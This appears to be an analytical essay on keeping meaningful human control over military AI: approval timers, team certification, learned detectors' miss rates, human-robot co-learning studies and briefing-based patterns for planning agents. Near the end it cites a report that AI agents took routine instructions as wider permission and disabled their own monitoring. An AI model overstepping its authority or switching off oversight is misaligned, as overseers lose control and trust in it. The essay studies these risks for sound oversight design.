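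Two more experts evaluated an interface for this pattern. Van Tuijn and colleagues report that the preferred level depended on the context and on the step. Four experts are enough to show that a single level can be awkward, but not that the mixed pattern works best, especially since different pairs judged the uniform and mixed versions. The researchers also list advantages they have not fully evaluated, such as letting one operator supervise several boats with less work. One disadvantage they list is that operators may lose track of who is in control.

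Splitting the work into steps makes it easier to check. An engineer can test whether a boat always waits for the operator before carrying out an action on the critical list. Someone still has to write that list, and context can change what belongs on it. Turning to avoid a fishing boat is routine, but the crew of a foreign patrol boat might see the same turn as a threat.

### When silence counts as approval

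In the mixed pattern, the boats carry out critical actions only after human approval. But the researchers also wrote a more detailed pattern for the interaction between the operator and the boats, with a "human-approved" mode in which a boat acts once the operator approves or a visible timer runs out. The mode's name is misleading because a boat can act without human approval.

Suppose a boat proposes to block the path of an approaching vessel and gives the operator 20 seconds to object. The operator is dealing with an alarm from another boat and doesn't see the proposal. After 20 seconds the first boat moves into the vessel's path. The operator had the formal power to stop it, so an investigation might well blame them, which would make them a moral crumple zone.

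Planners can lock critical tasks into the human-approved mode before the mission, so nobody can later switch them to autonomous execution. But the lock doesn't stop the timer, and Level 4 has the same weakness. Van Tuijn and colleagues place the human "in the loop" at this level, although that phrase usually means the machine waits for approval.

The timer also makes it impossible to verify that people make all the moral decisions. Choosing not to act can be a moral decision, so an operator who deliberately lets the timer run out has made one, but an operator who never saw the message has not. The boat can't distinguish the two cases because it receives no signal in either.

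There is a reasonable argument for acting on silence in some situations, such as when a fast attack craft is approaching and a boat that waits for an answer may be destroyed, along with the ship it protects. People can authorize a response in advance under narrow conditions, as crews do with the Goalkeeper system. The interface should label this as prior control so that the operator knows the boat will act without them. For other critical actions, the boat could hold its position when the timer runs out, like the circling drone.

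Van Tuijn and colleagues specify what happens if nobody responds, which most earlier patterns left open. Because the rule is explicit, a reader can find the problem before anyone builds the boat. The interaction pattern is still a concept, so it would be easy to change.

### Certifying a team

NATO's HFM-322 workshop proposed certifying human-machine teams. In aviation, authorities certify aircraft and license pilots separately. A team certificate would have to cover the operator and machine together, because a drone that is safe with one operator may not be safe with another who has less training or more drones to watch.

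For the surveillance drone, such a certificate might list the pattern, the software version, the operator's training and the number of drones per operator. It would also need to list the measured times and the conditions in which they hold, including the system's moral operational design domain. If the unit gives each operator a second drone, the handover might take 9 seconds instead of 6. The design with the holding action would still pass, but the one without it would need 16 seconds when only 10 are available. A certificate would therefore have to expire when the unit changes something the certificate depends on, and this could happen often in armed forces that rotate staff and update software.

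A pattern alone isn't enough to certify a team, because it supports human control but doesn't guarantee it. Van Diggelen and colleagues also wrote in their 2023 chapter that designing for this control is too complex for a simple checklist, which is a reason not to certify a team from its documents alone.

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend repeated laboratory tests, and one measure they suggest, moral ability, would suit a certifier. It covers whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. For someone who gives instructions beforehand, it depends on whether they can predict the moral context accurately enough. The researchers also want designers to write scenarios in which things go wrong. A certifier could use these to see what happens when the radio link fails during a handover, or when the operator is busy with another drone and doesn't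 answer.

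## Patterns for agents whose behavior is learned, 2019–2026

A certificate that names a software version is useful only if someone knows what that version does. Engineers who change a programmed drone can read the code they changed, but most of a learned agent's behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training, so people find out what it does mainly by testing it.

A pattern assigns the agent a role, such as watching for moral questions and calling the operator. The agent fills that role only as well as its training generalizes to situations outside its training examples. Retraining can also change the agent while the diagram stays the same. If engineers retrain the surveillance drone on desert footage, it might get better at spotting people on sand and worse at spotting them under trees, but the diagram would still show a machine that recognizes moral questions. The agents in the triage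 study avoided this problem because they followed simple rules.

Van Diggelen and colleagues expect human control to improve as a team gains experience, because people get better at predicting how a machine will respond. After the machine is retrained, some of what they have learned may be wrong. For example, an operator may have learned to pay less attention over orchards because the old version rarely missed anyone there, which becomes a bad habit if the new version misses more people.

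### Three types of AI

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues use NATO's division of AI into three types. The short names in this table are for convenience.

| Type | How it works | Examples | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed | It searches for solutions and follows instructions that people wrote | Guided torpedoes, military planning software | Easier, because the system typically responds to the same input in the same way |
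| Trained on data | It learns from past data and makes decisions about cases it has not met before | Software that recognizes objects in camera images | Partly indirect, through the choice of training examples |
| Socially adaptive | It uses models of the people and other actors around it and adapts to the situation | Self-driving logistics vehicles, highly autonomous drones | Harder, because people find the system less predictable |

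Control weakens from one row to the next because people have less to base their predictions on. An engineer can often work out what a guided torpedo will do from its program, but has to estimate what a trained system will do from tests. Tests of a socially adaptive system are less conclusive because its behavior also depends on who is around it. A supply truck that has adapted to cautious drivers at one base might behave differently among impatient drivers at another.

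The division is rough. Planning software that people programmed can still produce a plan nobody expected, and a language model fits two rows because it learns from large amounts of text and also adapts its answers to the person using it. The chapter's ten diagrams don't show which type of AI the machine is, although the same diagram is much easier to verify with a programmed machine than with a learned one. A designer would have to add the type of AI to the pattern's table.

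### Choosing examples as prior control

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe selecting training examples as a form of prior control. Someone who wants the drone to recognize funerals can collect pictures of funerals, and training on them will probably change what the drone does. The wider version of the NATO definition allows for control this early.

The definition also requires an informed choice, and the proposal is weakest on this requirement. Suppose the collector finds 2,000 pictures of funerals, nearly all showing people in dark clothes. The drone may learn to look for dark clothes. It would then miss a funeral where the mourners wear white, and call the operator about a line of people in dark coats at a bus stop. The collector chose the pictures carefully but could not tell from them what the drone would learn.

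A planner who forbids low flight over people can read the rule and see what it covers, which nobody can do with a trained detector. The drone may still sometimes fail to recognize a person.

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn that the frequency of objects or events in the training data can produce an unbalanced picture of a situation. Most surveillance flights pass over nothing of moral interest, so training data that mirrors ordinary flights will contain very few morally significant events, such as funerals.

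Engineers can test whether the collector's choice had the intended effect by training one version of the drone with the funeral pictures and another without them, then trying both on footage from villages the collector never used. If the version trained with the pictures calls the operator more often at funerals and no more often elsewhere, choosing the pictures was a form of control, at least for villages like those in the test. Without such a test, the collector has influenced the drone but can't predict the result well enough to have meaningful control over it.

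Even after a successful test, someone closer to the operation still has to decide whether to send the drone.

### A detector that misses some cases

In one of the military patterns, the machine recognizes moral questions and calls a human to decide them. In an example with invented numbers, a group of drones observes 1,000 contacts, 20 of which raise a moral question. In a familiar setting, a learned detector catches 95% of the moral cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 contacts. In a new setting, it catches only 80% of the moral cases.

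| Result | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases passed to the operator | 19 | 16 |
| Moral cases missed | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary contacts passed on needlessly | 98 | 98 |
| Total calls to the operator | 117 | 114 |

In the familiar setting, only about one call in six concerns a moral question. If each call takes 30 seconds, the operator spends almost an hour on calls and may start to dismiss them without checking them properly. In the new setting, there are four times as many missed cases, but the operator gets three fewer calls and has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

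Engineers could make the detector more sensitive. If it then caught 99% of the moral cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, it would miss one case in every 5,000 contacts instead of one in 1,000. But the operator would get 294 needless calls per 1,000 contacts and would need more than two and a half hours to answer every call.

A model checker can prove that every contact the detector flags reaches the operator, but not that the detector flags every case that needs a moral decision. When it misses one, the drone continues its routine and nobody makes the decision. A designer who uses this pattern therefore can't guarantee that people make all the moral decisions. The designer can at most report a detection rate, such as 95%, and the settings in which engineers measured it.

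Measuring the detector's miss rate takes many cases. If the detector catches all 59 moral cases in a test, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%, because a detector that missed 5% would have only a 4.8% chance of such a result (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). At 20 moral cases per 1,000 contacts, they would need to review about 3,000 contacts to find 59. A single miss would mean extending the test. The result applies only to that version of the detector and to similar settings.

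The drone operator could try to solve this by marking each needless call as a mistake. In the patterns that van Zoelen and colleagues derived from their 2022 workshop, the AI learns from such human feedback, and the researchers expect its work to improve over time. In their wildlife example, the AI presents hypotheses about animals to an expert, who has the final say on what is true.

But the operator never sees the missed cases, so the corrections contain no examples of them. A detector that learned only from these corrections could flag fewer contacts and miss even more funerals. To find missed cases, someone would also have to review contacts that the detector did not flag. In the familiar setting there are 883 of these, and a random sample of 100 would have only about an 11% chance of including the one missed case.

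### People and robots that adapt to each other

Some researchers treat learning as part of teamwork and study how people and machines adapt to each other. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) had 18 students cross a field with a robot on a leash. Each team started with 60 points, lost one every second and gained ten for each hidden virtual object it reached. The robot's side of the team had the objects' locations, while the student could see the way to the finish. Students could lead by pulling the leash or follow by letting it hang loose.

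Over four rounds, the students rated the collaboration as increasingly fluent, although they worked in very different ways. Those who led more tended to find the robot less cooperative. The robot did not learn, because an experimenter steered it by fixed rules.

Van Zoelen and colleagues described this mutual adjustment, called co-adaptation, as a design pattern. They recommend it when the partners don't know the best strategy and can't easily put what they know into words. They list mistakes and lost time during adaptation as drawbacks. In their example, a robot arm holds up a heavy part while a person works on it. The person comes to trust the arm and may climb onto the part, but the arm can't support the added weight. In a military team, an operator could likewise overestimate a drone that had handled every easy case well.

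*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) studied a robot that learned. Each of 24 participants worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. Only the robot could lift or break large rocks, but it had no model of how the rocks would fall. Each team did five runs with an easier pile and three with a harder one. The harder pile contained a rock that neither partner could lift, and if it fell on the victim, the rescue failed.

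The robot used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those with higher expected rewards. In each phase of the task, the robot chose among three strategies the researchers had programmed: picking up all kinds of rocks, taking a more passive approach to large rocks, and breaking rocks.

The reward was always negative and depended on how long the team took and how much extra harm it did to the victim. Each of the three strategies started with an expected reward of 0, and the robot chose the one with the highest expected reward. If the expected reward for picking up all rocks fell to −20 after one run, for example, the robot would next try one of the other two, which were still at 0. The robot therefore tried all three strategies in the first three runs and then chose from experience.

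Of the 21 participants whose behavior the researchers could classify, eight did not adapt to the robot, six alternated between working and waiting for it to act, and seven guided it, for example by waiting on top of a rock they wanted it to break. These seven participants' robots began to favor the passive and breaking strategies before the harder pile appeared, so the participants' learning seems to have affected what the robots learned. Van Zoelen and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

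The other results are discouraging for anyone who wants to verify such a robot. The individual robots did not reliably settle on a sequence of strategies within eight runs. Participants' ratings of fluency also fell when the harder pile appeared, probably because what they had learned often no longer worked. This happened with only three strategies to choose from and a modest change in the task.

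Van Zoelen and colleagues argue that settling on one solution is a poor goal in a changing environment. They would rather have the robot learn sequences of interaction that work and store them as rules. Stored rules would also help with verification because an engineer can read and check them, though the engineer would still have to find out whether the robot applies them in the right situations.

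The recordings also showed 23 recurring patterns of interaction. Five were stable ways of working, such as preventing damage that the partner might cause, and 18 were sudden changes, such as starting to act when the partner does. A team design pattern describes how a designer wants a team to work, so comparing it with these observed patterns during a trial could reveal that the team no longer works as its diagram shows.

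### When the human gives way

Adaptation changes people as well as robots. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes an experiment where participants initially preferred the worse of two goals. When only the robot adapted, 15 of 17 participants guided it to that goal in every trial. When adaptation went both ways, nine of 16 had switched to the better goal by the last trial. Only one of those who changed their preference gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behavior.

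The switch improved the team's score, so it counts as a success when the task is moving an object. In a moral decision it would be a problem, because the machine's behavior would have changed the person's choice. The 2023 military rule doesn't allow a machine that kind of influence. If a drone drifted lower each time its operator sent it up, the operator might eventually stop correcting it and accept less privacy for the villagers. Designers can avoid this by limiting mutual adaptation to ordinary work, such as how the drone and its operator divide up a search area. The altitude over people would then stay fixed unless a person changed it.

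### Making the learning explicit

The participants in the rock experiment could not talk to their robot about what either of them had learned. Van Zoelen and colleagues later proposed a team design pattern for co-learning that adds this conversation:

1. The human and the agent adapt to each other while they work.
2. One of them recognizes a way of working that is worth keeping and tells the other.
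3. They discuss and refine it until they agree on its value and use.
4. They store it in a shared vocabulary, so that both can use it again.

The pattern lets people inspect an adaptation that might otherwise go unnoticed. The second step is the difficult one, because someone has to recognize what is happening. Students who described videos of such teams had trouble expressing cases in which the human was directing the robot, although many noticed it.

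In *A study into Human AI Co-Learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch (2021) tested an exchange in which the human taught the robot a rule and the robot explained how the rule would affect its future behavior. Participants got better at finding out what the robot didn't know and at changing its behavior, but the team performed no better.

The robot could give a reliable explanation because the rule was part of the knowledge that governed its behavior. A neural network that has trained on new pictures contains no such rule, so any explanation of what the network will do next is a prediction that engineers have to test.

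*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on ways to help people learn, in which 45 participants, some from the Netherlands Defence Academy, searched a simulated earthquake area with a robot. One group learned only from experience, while the other also used learning design patterns, in which one partner explained something, gave the other a task or asked them to reflect on an obstacle.

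The learning patterns improved people's knowledge of the robot and the task. For example, 65% of those who used them noticed that mud slowed the robot down, compared with 32% of the others. Eighteen of the 23 people with the patterns could say how to detect a coming earthquake, compared with eight of the 22 without them. The people with the patterns also found the task more mentally demanding. They did not rate the collaboration as more fluent, and their teams did not perform better.

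Better understanding may be valuable for meaningful human control even without better performance, because people who give a machine a goal need to predict how it will pursue that goal. One part of the experiment came close to testing such predictions by asking participants to draw the route they expected the robot to take after it had worked with them for a while. Of 44 people, 14 still drew a route through mud, and the groups did not differ. Those 14 were wrong if their robot had learned to avoid mud by then. This robot followed programmed rules, so an agent with more freedom to learn would probably be harder to predict.

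Van Zoelen's 2025 dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, tested software that let people record useful ways of working and share them with the machine. Teams with the software improved more over time than teams without it, but the benefit did not last in more complex situations. People rated the collaboration much more highly with the software. They also used it to direct the machine, which broke the pattern of mutual adaptation.

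Van Zoelen regards this as a risk because the machine becomes a tool again and can contribute less. Armed forces might see it as an advantage, because a way of working that an operator has written down resembles an instruction. An engineer can check whether the machine follows it, and a commander can forbid it. But the operator has to foresee when the written method applies, as with any other form of prior control.

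### A feedback loop from governance to operation

If an agent can change after its first approval, someone has to keep checking it. Researchers at TNO propose doing this with a socio-technical feedback loop, which Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, presented for an international summit hosted by the Dutch government. It consists of four loops, one inside another:

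- **Governance.** Legislators and others set the laws and principles.
- **Design.** Designers specify what the people and the AI each do, which is where a team design pattern would come in.
- **Development.** Engineers build the system and test it, and the organization prepares its people to use it.
- **Operation.** The unit uses the system and reports what happens.

Each larger loop sets limits for the smaller ones and receives feedback from them. Heijnen and colleagues use the example of a base in a city to show why several levels are needed. Attackers have been driving cars full of explosives at the gate, so the commander installs rapid-fire guns that a guard can activate remotely. The guns might hit bystanders, and the guard might misidentify a car. People make moral decisions when they allow such guns at all, when they install them at this gate and when they order them to fire.

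Suppose the guard also has a learned system that recognizes suspicious cars, and the attackers switch to delivery vans. The guard reports that the system misses vans, so engineers retrain it and test the new version. It now flags many innocent deliveries, and the designers have to work out whether the guard still has time to check each one. If not, the commander may need to move the deliveries to another gate. The diagram still shows the machine flagging and the guard deciding, but the arrangement no longer works without these other changes.

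Elands and colleagues want a team of military users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others to approve the system for a specific mission. The team assesses the risk of unintentional harm, states the goals and values, and decides how to represent them in the system. Simple rules may be enough for a predictable system in a limited setting. Elands and colleagues propose a mathematical model of harm for complex, time-critical cases in which people can act only beforehand. The team then tests the system, for instance in simulations, and repeats the check periodically.

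They acknowledge that no institution yet decides whether such a team represents everyone it should, and that the method still needs a lot of research. The method's timing is also a problem for learned agents. If engineers need 3,000 contacts to test a detector, they may not be able to test a new version every week. Units could freeze an agent during a mission and update it only after tests, but they would lose some of the benefits of learning in the field.

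The approval also has to limit where the agent may operate. A detector's limits depend on how closely the surroundings resemble its test data, so a drone could exceed those limits when it snows, even inside the approved area.

Elands and colleagues require a human to take over during operation when the machine's model of the world doesn't cover the situation. Something must detect this, but a learned agent can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. In their example, armed drones attack a UN compound as refugees approach it. The commander avoids shooting down drones above the refugees until her video fails. She then switches the defenses to automatic, because the machine still receives the data she has lost. If the machine met a situation its model didn't cover, control would return to a commander who couldn't see the refugees.

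### AI in headquarters

An AI system's contribution is harder to see in a headquarters, where it may summarize reports or propose plans that a commander then adopts. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expect such systems to produce many possible plans very quickly. They warn that people could end up supervising the output without understanding it well enough to intervene.

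They also describe how commanders keep control over human subordinates. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including the risks, the timing and what they need. Either briefing can expose a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. During the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, American units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit.

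A designer could build a pattern for an AI planning agent from these briefings. The following sketch is an illustration:

1. An officer gives the agent a goal and the limits of its authority.
2. The agent restates both, and the officer corrects any mistakes.
3. The agent presents its plan, the risks and the actions that need approval.
4. The officer approves specific actions, and separate software blocks all others.
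5. The agent stops and asks when the situation no longer matches the plan.

Engineers can enforce the fourth step whatever the agent has learned, because the software that blocks unapproved actions doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The briefings provide weaker evidence than they would with a human, because a captain who restates an order correctly has usually understood it and will answer for the result, while a language model can do the same and later act outside the order. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than intended ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring").

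Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass judged in 2024 that machines lacked the skills for human-machine teaming. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks and at working in groups, so that objection is now weaker. But the teaming pattern also requires justified trust, and an agent that plans well may still misjudge what it is allowed to do. For moral decisions, "not yet feasible" remains a reasonable judgment until agents have kept to an assigned role in trials with people.

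Armies already have a suitable setting for such trials in the exercises Madison and colleagues describe, where a headquarters staff practices exchanging information and preparing orders under simulated conditions. An agent could play the logistics officer on some staffs and a person could play it on others. Halfway through, the evaluators could close a road, withdraw one of the agent's permissions and give it a fact that another officer urgently needs. They would then record whether the agent passes on the fact, stays within its new limits and asks for help in time. After the agent is retrained, they would have to repeat the exercise to learn whether the pattern still holds.
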